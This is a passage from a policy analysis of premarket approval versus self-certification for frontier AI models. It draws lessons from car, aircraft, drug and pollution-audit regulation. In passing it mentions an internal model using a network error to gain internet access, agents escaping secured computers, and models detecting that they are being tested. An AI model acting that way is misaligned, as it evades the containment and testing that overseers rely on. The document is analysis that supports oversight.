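| Talks between Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune | stalled |
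| SAFE AI Act | outline published on 19 November |
| Anthropic's draft bill | company proposal |

The June draft drew early criticism from a safety group, which said it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 other AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

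Lieu, a Democrat, proposes to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Warner's bill would have given an AI Safety Board access to models for 45 days, compared with 30 days under President Trump's voluntary scheme.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week, but the talks stalled. The latest attempt, the SAFE AI Act, comes from the House and would also create a power to block a release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced it in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The act is still an outline, and the hardest drafting remains, above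 all the wording of what would trigger the power to block.

### The example model

Like California's law, the FRONTIER Act wouldn't reach the example model's ordinary failures. Suppose Congress extended both designs to cover them.

A verifier would ask whether the model's benefits outweigh its risks. A verifier that counted the full $2.00 gain from each task would be satisfied with the 3,000 clean trials. One that counted only $0.10 would recommend about 27,000 more trials. The developer could disagree and release the model anyway.

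The government would then have to prove that the model fails more than once in 10,000 tasks. Since 3,000 trials without a failure can't prove that, the model would stay on sale. If anything, those trials are evidence that the model meets the limit. A model exactly at the limit would complete them without a failure 74% of the time, while one that failed ten times as often would do so only 5% of the time.

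Evidence would arrive quickly after release. At a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, customers running 10 million tasks a day would suffer 10,000 serious failures on the first day. If the government needed three days to collect reports and block the model, society would suffer a net loss of $27 million, after counting a gain of $0.10 a task. Requiring 30 days of testing before release would have avoided that loss, but if the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the delay would have cost society at least $15 million.

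If those are the only two possibilities, allowing release costs less on average as long as the chance of the worse rate is below about 36%. An official who first thought the two equally likely would estimate that chance at about 5% after seeing the clean trials, so release would be the better choice. But if customers took a month to notice their missing records, the loss would rise to $270 million, and the two policies would cost about the same on average.

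## What cars, aircraft, medicines and pollution audits show

Letting a model go on sale and blocking it later works only if someone notices its failures quickly and reports them honestly. Nobody has run such a system for frontier models, but other industries have decades of experience with self-certification, premarket approval and private auditors.

### Cars: who certifies and who writes the standard

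An American carmaker decides for itself whether a new car meets the safety standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which cover features such as brakes, seat belts and roof strength. According to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025), the law requires each standard to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety. The carmaker must take "reasonable care" in certifying that a car complies, and can then sell it without seeking approval.

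NHTSA checks cars after they go on sale. According to its *OVSC Mission*, it buys new cars from dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a car seems to fail, the maker can inspect the car and question the laboratory's staff. If the evidence holds up, the agency tells the maker that a recall looks necessary. If the maker still refuses, the agency can hold a public hearing and then rule that the car doesn't comply. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that the test conditions in the standards govern the agency's own testing, so a maker can base its certification on other evidence.

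In the European Union, a new type of car needs approval before it goes on sale. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a national authority appoints a testing body, called a technical service, and approves the type only if it meets the requirements. The maker then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. Other member states must normally accept the approval, so one lenient authority could let a bad design into the whole EU market. The European Commission therefore audits the authorities' procedures and rechecks a random sample of their approvals.

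The older European procedure relied mainly on tests of prototypes, according to the German carmakers' association, VDA. Now each country must also test cars already on the market, with at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles. A country that registers two million new vehicles a year has to run at least 50 tests. If it tested a random sample of 50 and every car passed, the results would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, by the 3/n rule. The Commission also runs its own tests, and can't use the technical service that did a vehicle's original tests.

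| Decision | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | NHTSA | EU law |
| Evidence before sale | the maker's | tests for the approval authority |
| Verdict | the maker | a national approval authority |
| Checks after sale | NHTSA's tests of cars bought from dealers | national and Commission tests |

*Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to showing which system produces safer cars. It uses crash records to estimate the risk of serious injury or death for people in each region's cars, then applies both estimates to the same set of crashes. For American front and side crashes, the estimated risk was 3.5% in US cars and 2.3% in EU cars. For rollovers, it was 7.1% in US cars and 12.8% in EU cars.

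Neither difference is certain. In front and side crashes, the 95% interval ran from a 5.1 percentage point advantage for EU cars to a 2.7 point advantage for US cars. *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety*, by the European road safety campaign group ETSC, cites an industry-commissioned study as showing that EU cars were 33% safer in such crashes. That figure roughly matches Flannagan and colleagues' averages, but it leaves out the uncertainty and the rollover crashes.

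Even a precise result wouldn't settle whether approval works better than self-certification. The two regions have different safety standards as well as different procedures, and their drivers may choose different cars. Flannagan and colleagues, whose work a carmakers' association sponsored, acknowledge that crash records can't establish the cause. They also counted only people inside the cars. ETSC points out that the United States has no pedestrian protection rules, so a comparison that included pedestrians might give a different result.

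American car regulation is a poor precedent for AI developers that write their own safety standards. Governments could still copy its practice of buying cars anonymously by testing hosted models through ordinary customer accounts. The developer then couldn't prepare a special version for the inspector, although the model might still detect that it was being tested.

### Aircraft: when the maker's staff do the regulator's work

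Aircraft need approval before sale. Good Morning America explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of the certification to manufacturers under Organization Designation Authorization, a programme required by Congress. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives do that work on the agency's behalf. This saves the government from hiring a second set of aircraft engineers, but it means Boeing pays people who are supposed to check its designs.

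The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's flight-control computer had a new feature, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used readings from one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. The same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

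*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation by the House Transportation Committee, blames the aircraft's crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It describes the agency as suffering from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) highlights the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

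The committee's preliminary findings described "inherent conflicts of interest" among the delegated staff, and Business Jet Traveler reports that in several cases they did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. One of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't take them to the FAA, and Boeing didn't adequately change the design.

Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA looked at MCAS. According to the committee's findings, quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. The FAA's current guidance says that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, but that rule gives little protection if the manufacturer misclassifies the system.

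Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which is more critical than Dickson was. Flying had also become much safer over the previous two decades, while manufacturers' employees were doing certification work, so the failure of one aircraft does not justify condemning all delegation.

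Like the FAA, an AI agency would be tempted to delegate because the companies it regulates employ most of the experts. If developers' employees do the agency's testing, they should have to report their concerns directly to the agency, which should protect them from dismissal for doing so.

The MAX was also the twelfth aircraft derived from a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. A developer could similarly describe a very different AI model as an update to an approved one. If the agency accepted that description, it might not examine the feature that mattered most.

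Approval didn't remove the need for quick withdrawal, either. Airlines were still flying the MAX more than four months after the first crash. An official who has approved a product may be slow to admit that it is dangerous, which is a reason to let someone else order its withdrawal. European law similarly requires the authorities that approve cars to work independently of those that check them on the market.

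### Medicines: the cost of waiting and the right standard of proof

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator approves a bad product. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worry more about good products that arrive late or never. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for this concern in a 1973 study of the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs worked. He found that far fewer new drugs reached the market afterwards, and estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. The size of that loss depends on how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, which nobody could observe.

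Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked how strict the test for a new drug should be. A typical trial gives the drug to one group of n patients and a placebo to another. If patients' results vary with a standard deviation of σ, the researchers calculate:

Z = (average result with the drug − average result with the placebo) / (σ√(2/n))

The drug passes if Z is above a set value, by convention 1.96, which gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Companies usually make the trial large enough to give an effective drug an 80% chance of passing. Trial designers borrowed these figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product doesn't leave a dying patient without treatment.

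Montazerhodjat and Lo instead looked for the trial design that would do the least expected harm to patients. They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug with side effects and from rejecting an effective one. They also counted the harm to patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial, then chose the trial's size and pass mark together.

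For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best rule would let an ineffective drug pass 27.9% of the time, compared with 1.2% for prostate cancer. The table also shows how these thresholds would affect an effective drug's chance of passing if the trial stayed at its conventional size.

| Rule | Z needed to pass | Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Chance that an effective drug fails |
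|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.96 | 2.5% | 20% |
| Best for pancreatic cancer | 0.59 | 27.9% | about 1% |
| Best for prostate cancer | 2.26 | 1.2% | about 29% |

So the FDA's usual standard was much too strict for one disease and too lenient for another. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) cited the paper while arguing that the FDA is "far too conservative", but the prostate cancer result suggests the opposite. Montazerhodjat and Lo called it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise the agency as too strict or too lenient without considering how severe the disease is. A later version of the analysis was published as *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019).

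An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to set different confidence thresholds, accepting weaker evidence for a model that gives hospitals urgently needed protection against hackers than for a slightly better writing assistant. But nobody has figures comparable to the disease data for the harm that frontier models might do. Also, a patient with pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, whereas a model might put the hospital's neighbours at risk without benefiting them.

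### The beta-blocker argument

Opponents of premarket approval for AI often point to beta blockers, a group of heart drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, written after Kevin Hassett compared AI models to drugs, uses them as its main example. According to the article, the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article also cites expert estimates that such delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

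A three-year delay is plausible and could have caused many deaths, but the article names no expert and gives no calculation for the death toll. It also puts deaths from all FDA delays in the tens of thousands per decade, which is hard to reconcile with its figure for beta blockers. If delays to beta blockers alone caused 2,000 deaths a year, they would account for 20,000 in a decade, leaving few for all other delayed drugs.

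The ten years between the two approvals are weaker evidence than they look. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA hasn't approved, so some patients could have received propranolol for high blood pressure before 1978. Faster approval would also have caused some harm. Practolol, another beta blocker, went on sale in Britain in the early 1970s, but its maker had to withdraw it because it damaged some patients' eyes. An estimate of the net harm from delay would count the injuries it prevented as well as the deaths it caused. The beta-blocker case therefore supports the claim that delay can kill, but not the particular number of deaths attributed to it.

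The article's comparison of timetables is also misleading. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current, but most of those years are spent on research and trials. The FDA's own review takes six to ten months. Even a review that short would take up at least 40% of a model's useful life, and possibly all of it, so the worry about delay is justified.

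### Pollution audits: an experiment in Gujarat

The evidence from cars, aircraft and medicines consists only of case studies and statistical comparisons, but private auditing has been tested in a randomised experiment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

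Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions on three visits and sent the results to the regulator. Auditors needed a licence, could lose it for false reports and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while taking the measurements properly in a textile factory cost around 40,000. Many auditors had apparently skipped some of the measurements.

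The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover honest work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

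Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

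About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, and the dirtiest factories had made most of the cuts. Accurate reports put those factories at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, including closing a factory or cutting off its electricity, for those far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Still, this is the best evidence available on how to pay AI verifiers. It favours paying them from a common fund, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, over letting developers choose their own, as the FRONTIER Act would. Gujarat already licensed its auditors and limited how long they could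 serve a client, but those safeguards had not been enough.

Random re-checks would work for the example model. Suppose a verifier runs 3,000 trials, sees ten serious failures and reports none. A regulator that repeats a random fifth of the trials has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the ten, and will catch the verifier if the model fails the same way again. If the verifier hides only two failures, the chance falls to 36%. Two failures are enough for the model to miss the developer's limit of 1 in 500, so the regulator might need to repeat more than a fifth of the trials.

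More honest auditing alone might change developers' behaviour less than it changed the factories', because the FRONTIER Act sets no penalty for a developer that rejects its verifier's advice.

### What is different about AI

The engineers in Gujarat could catch a false report because the state had set a limit for each pollutant and everyone measured pollutants the same way. NHTSA also has an agreed test for brakes. AI has no settled standards for the most serious dangers, so re-checking a verifier's work could show that it reported its results truthfully, but not that it ran the right tests.

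Models also change faster than the products these regulators deal with. A car that NHTSA buys from a dealer is still good evidence about other cars of that type months later, but a developer can change a hosted model overnight. A regulator that wanted to test models the way NHTSA tests cars would have to keep testing throughout the year and make developers announce every significant change.

People who never use a model can be harmed by it. AI Now Institute distinguishes the organisations that buy AI systems from the people those systems are used on, such as job applicants, who are often less powerful and may have no say in the purchase. The victims of an attack carried out with a model may have no other connection to it. Pollution is the closest match among the four cases, since a factory's customers don't breathe its smoke and have little reason to demand cleaner production. Drug regulation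 fits less well, because the patient who takes the risk can at least weigh it with a doctor.

Once a model's weights are public, copying makes it much harder to withdraw than a car or an aircraft. A carmaker can ask owners to bring their cars in for repair, and a government can ground every aircraft of one type, but nobody can recall every copy of the model. Most car owners are also glad to have a dangerous fault repaired, whereas some people who keep a copy of a dangerous model will want it because of the capabilities that make it dangerous.

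## Should a government have the final say before release?

The argument for premarket approval has five premises:

1. Some releases can cause grave harm that nobody can undo.
2. Developers bear only part of that harm and compete with one another, so they accept too much risk.
3. A public body would judge better, or at least without that conflict of interest.
4. The harm it prevented would outweigh the cost of delay.
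5. Approval is lawful and can work in practice.

All five have to hold. Someone who accepts the first two but doubts the third might prefer heavier liability to an agency with a veto. A separate argument from legitimacy is about who is entitled to decide, and it doesn't require the public body to be the better judge.

### Harm that nobody can undo

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares advanced models to nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens and argues that the government must act before people get hurt.

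Opponents reply that developers can correct most mistakes after release. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was switching both models off. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, adds that American law normally deals with harmful publications after they appear, by holding people liable for fraud or defamation. Castro also thinks the deeper problem is insecure code and unpatched systems, which attackers were already exploiting without advanced AI.

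This view is hardest to defend for models with published weights. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that once weights are public, there is no company where a supervisor could be stationed. Nobody can withdraw the model either, so if the example model fails once in 1,000 tasks, it would keep costing society a net $9 million a day.

Switching off a hosted model also gets harder as more people depend on it. Anthropic described its June shutdown as the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. An official who knew that hospitals used a model might hesitate for days before shutting it down.

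The first premise is therefore strong for published weights. For hosted models, it holds mainly where serious harm could happen before anyone noticed, or where an attacker could keep what the model produced. No released model is known to have caused a mass-casualty disaster, so estimates of the worst harm are still forecasts.

### Whether developers accept too much risk

The developer of the example model chose a lenient limit because it pays only $50 of the $1,000 cost of each failure. Real developers also race one another. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* explains that companies investing more in safety release their models later, lose customers, and may lose the investors they need to pay for their next model. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and says OpenAI cut its testing time under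 the same pressure.

Defenders of self-certification answer that lawsuits and reputation already restrain developers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without being told to by a regulator. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes a lawsuit brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The judge refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, and the parties later settled.

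That settlement left open how much care a developer owes. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises two further problems: a court has to separate faults in a model from mistakes by the company that built a product on it, and insurers have little past data for pricing the risk. A bankrupt developer also can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Even perfect liability might not stop a race. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and the law makes each pay for all the harm its own model causes. If a developer releases now, it expects to pay $30 million for accidents. Another month of testing would reduce that to $5 million. The two would split $100 million of business equally if they released together, but a developer that released a month earlier would get $90 million of it. Each developer's expected profit is then:

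| | Its competitor releases now | Its competitor tests for a month |
|---|---|---|
| It releases now | $20 million | $60 million |
| It tests for a month | $5 million | $45 million |

Each developer earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release without testing and make $20 million each. If both had tested, they would have made $45 million each. Neither can fix this alone, but a rule that requires both to test can.

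In this example, a compulsory month of testing would be enough, without a government verdict on each model. An article in the legal publication Lawfare describes "a race to the bottom on safety" and points to the American brokerage industry, where a self-regulatory body, FINRA, makes binding rules that the government can approve or modify. The Frontier Model Forum could play that role for AI, since every major developer except xAI belongs to it, but it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

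Developers have incentives to accept too much risk, and the recent delays show only that they sometimes resist. This is a clearer case for common rules than for an agency with a veto.

### Whether a public body would judge better

OpenAI doesn't want the government to have a veto, but its *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes a good case for the government's expertise. It says the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no private company can replicate. A developer may know its model better than any official, but it may not know which terrorist group is missing only one step in making a weapon.

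Hiring is a harder problem. Lorica expects agencies to struggle to find enough people who understand frontier models, and Khan notes that a testing agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. But Lorica also says that it isn't sufficient for companies to grade their own work, a judgement that carries some weight because Lorica is generally wary of new regulation.

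A small agency could keep up with premarket reviews only if it had few enough products to review. Suppose it had 36 reviewers, as many people as the EU's evaluation unit had in August, and assigned six of them to each review for two months. It could finish 36 reviews a year. That would be more than enough if five developers each released four models a year. But if each developer updated one model every month and every update needed a review, the agency would receive 60 applications a year and fall further behind each year.

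A public body also has conflicts of interest. The companies it regulates might capture it, as Boeing partly captured the Federal Aviation Administration. Carpenter (2024) asks whether approval carries a real risk of capture and how that risk might develop in AI, which has only a few large developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests panels drawn from several groups, technical staff inside the regulator, and cooling-off periods, which limit moves between the regulator and the industry. Cooling-off periods would make hiring even harder, because engineers might not join an agency if they had to wait a long time before returning to industry.

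Politicians could also capture the approval process. The Center for American Progress, which generally opposes the Trump administration, describes how the White House could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Castro, who opposes approval altogether, notes that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases.

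These warnings are about what could happen, but the summer's events make them hard to dismiss. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation essay, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that Washington had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Published standards would help, because a company could compare its treatment with a competitor's. The Center for American Progress also wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override of any restriction. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adds oversight boards and sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless lawmakers renew them.

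Requiring approval may also favour large firms. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that these firms can pay lawyers and survive a delayed release, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers can't. A $5 million application would take 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget but half of a $10 million one. A government could reduce this problem by exempting small developers, but it could then miss a dangerous model from one of them.

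The present voluntary scheme can also favor leading companies. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that they can gain from a system of secret designations and "trusted partners" because they, unlike smaller competitors, help write the rules. A public procedure that treated all applicants alike might protect competition better than private talks with the White House.

Competition policy and safety policy may conflict. Another competitor usually lowers prices, but it also gives every developer a stronger reason to release models early. A regulator that doesn't want fewer companies could still slow that race by setting common rules.

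Officials don't have the developer's commercial interest in a release, but that alone doesn't show that they would make better decisions. The quality of their decisions would also depend on whom the agency hires, what it must publish and who can overrule it.

### Whether the delay is worth it

While an agency holds back a good model, the people who need it go without its benefits. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* mentions faster diagnosis, new drugs and better security for hospitals. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicts that compulsory vetting would add little security and significantly harm innovation and competition. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that US restrictions could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals.

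The comparison between harm and delay can be written as a formula. Suppose a review delays each model by D days, and that a day's use of a typical model is worth b. Let q be the share of models that are dangerous and that their developers would have released anyway. The review catches a share c of these, and each would have caused harm H. Leaving aside the cost of running the agency and of refusing safe models, the review is worth having if:

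q × c × H > D × b

If the review takes 30 days and each day's use is worth $50 million, the delay costs $1.5 billion per model. The table shows how many dangerous models there would have to be for the review to be worth that cost, assuming it catches half of them.

| Harm from one dangerous release | Share of models that must be dangerous |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | it never pays |
| $10 billion | more than 30% |
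| $100 billion | more than 3% |
| $1 trillion | more than 0.3% |

The first row weakens the case for reviewing every model. California treats $1 billion of property damage in one incident as catastrophic, but on these figures a 30-day review that prevented only such incidents would cost more than it saved. The last row shows why people who fear much larger disasters are willing to accept the delay. Neither side can measure q. Each bad model that a developer voluntarily holds back leaves one fewer for an agency to catch.

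Foreign competition reduces the benefit of refusing a model. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm at a constant rate over two years, but a foreign developer publishes an equally capable one after six months. Refusing the first model then prevents at most a quarter of the harm, and the 3% in the table rises to 12%. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

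An agency can also reduce the harm from delay by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Even *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls this reasonable. Early access helps less with benefits that come from wide use, such as better medical advice for people who can't get an appointment.

The studies of drug delay suggest that people can die waiting for approval, but their figures don't apply to AI. A short review limited to models with very dangerous abilities could easily be worth the delay, while a six-month review of every update almost certainly wouldn't be. For reviews between those extremes, the answer depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is and how much benefit one would give up to avoid it.

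### Free speech and the power to license

The First Amendment generally stops American officials from requiring people to get permission before they publish. Castro thinks a licensing system for AI models would conflict with that tradition, because models are more like publishing or speech than like drugs.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a more limited version of the objection. A rule about AI can restrict people who use it to speak or who want to read or hear what it produces, even though AI itself isn't human. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) separates rules that target a viewpoint, target a subject, or ignore content. An agency that refused models for criticising the president would be targeting a viewpoint, while a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen targets a subject. A test of whether an agent can break out of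 a secured computer looks more like a rule about conduct.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* examines how courts might treat these differences. It predicts that courts would give weights little protection, because they instruct a machine and people don't use them to exchange ideas. A model's output is more likely to be protected, as speech by the person using the model. The government would have to show that its safety tests were substantially related to an important interest if a court thought they ignored content, or narrowly tailored to a compelling interest if the court thought they targeted it.

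According to the paper, approval could survive even the stricter test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an organisation from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, and did not require proof that those groups were about to attack the United States. By analogy, the government could probably restrict a model that helps people make biological weapons before anyone had used it that way, but a court might find the danger of losing control of a model too abstract.

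If a court saw approval as a licence to speak, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* says the agency would need four safeguards:

- clear standards
- prompt decisions
- access to a judge
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The last safeguard would change premarket approval a great deal, because the agency would have to justify its refusals. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug if the company hasn't proved it safe. An AI agency bound by this safeguard might have to approve a model when the evidence was inconclusive. Approval would then work much like a reserve power to block a release, with a waiting period added. According to the paper, these safeguards wouldn't be necessary if the tests counted as neutral rules about conduct.

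TechFreedom, a technology policy group, is more doubtful about regulation. Its *AI outputs are protected by the First Amendment* says that states have some room to act, but that the room is narrow and legislatures aren't staying within it. The judge's refusal to dismiss the Character.AI case supports the opposite view, but a trial court's ruling on a claim for damages doesn't decide whether an agency may stop a release. Even the publisher of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* calls the paper a starting point.

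Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before the government could require a license to release a model. The Supreme Court now expects agencies to have clear authority from Congress before they decide questions of great economic or political importance, and whether to license AI would be such a question. Just Security likewise argues that the president couldn't lawfully create a compulsory permit system by executive order without relying on a statute.

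Ordinary rulemaking would then be slow. White House review of a draft rule can take up to 90 days, public comment typically takes 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take another 90. Together these steps can take as long as 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer comments. By comparison, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview in 63 days. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, but that would also remove some of the checks on it.

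### Foreign and open models

A law requiring approval before sale can apply to foreign companies that sell in the country, as drug law does. Such a law works less well on a model that anyone can download. Castro argues that American companies would bear the burden while determined wrongdoers got similar abilities from models published abroad.

The current federal framework, which excludes open models, does little about this. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a separate dispute over access and procurement will determine how the government treats Chinese models. The framework also relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that."

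A government could still stop domestic developers from publishing dangerous weights and forbid domestic cloud companies to host unapproved foreign models. Those rules would reduce careless use, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who had a copy and enough computing power. The US government faced a similar problem in 1979, when a federal court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject.

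Approval can prevent the most harm while only a few companies can build a dangerous model. After that, one country's refusal to approve a model mainly delays the harm, which is useful only if somebody uses the time to work on vaccines, software repairs or an agreement with other countries.

### Models that never reach the market

A rule about release doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only internally. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out that a developer may not discover that a model is dangerous until after training it. Even if the developer never releases the model, someone could steal it or deploy it by accident.

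An agency that examined models only before sale would have had no say in two recent incidents. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, Lorica reports, an internal OpenAI model used a network error in September to get some internet access, and the company suspended part of its training until it had improved its defences.

Strict approval could even widen the gap. While waiting for permission, a developer could use its model to write code and design a successor. If the agency refused to approve the model, the developer could keep using it this way indefinitely and gain an advantage the public couldn't see. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly debated keeping future models internal.

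One solution is to require an assessment before a developer uses a model to help build the next one. Lorica describes this as practical in principle but raises the question of who would set the criteria and judge the result. It expresses more doubt about proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because the public wouldn't give the model access to a developer's research tools and training systems. Such a rule would also expose customers to the model before its developer had used it for research.

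The government could start by finding out what happens inside the companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes further and proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, as the Pentagon stations inspectors in weapons factories. According to Lorica, Anthropic has already given METR researchers access similar to an employee's, but it did so voluntarily.

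### Regulating companies instead of models

Examiners inside a company would look at much more than its next release. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate large developers as companies, much as it regulates banks. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

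Their first reason is that a model's properties are a poor trigger for regulation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. A law could instead cover models with dangerous properties, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties.

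Two models can also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a powerful agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own review, but somebody inside the company could connect them. Reviewing models one at a time would also miss an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems or a thief who steals a new training method.

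Regulating companies instead of models also makes updates easier to handle. An agency that approves models has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer might report regularly on dangerous abilities it had found and, between reports, disclose any major decision likely to increase risk, whether or not it involved a new model.

A company might split itself into subsidiaries to stay below the law's spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. They take more seriously the objection that a developer spending $50 million, too little for the law to apply, might eventually build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. They admit they have no very good answer to this, though they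 recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure.

This proposal specifies whom the law covers, but not who has the final say on a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it could support anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspections and licences used in nuclear power. A regulator could supervise a company continuously and also require approval for its riskiest releases.

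Ball has since described a lighter version. According to a summary by SmarterX, his June 2026 essay proposed that government-certified auditors check each developer against its own safety framework. As with the Illinois audits, the weakness is that the company would still choose how much risk to accept. Ball joined OpenAI at around that time, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* discusses, so he had an interest in the outcome, though the proposal's merits don't depend on that.

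### Who is entitled to choose the risk

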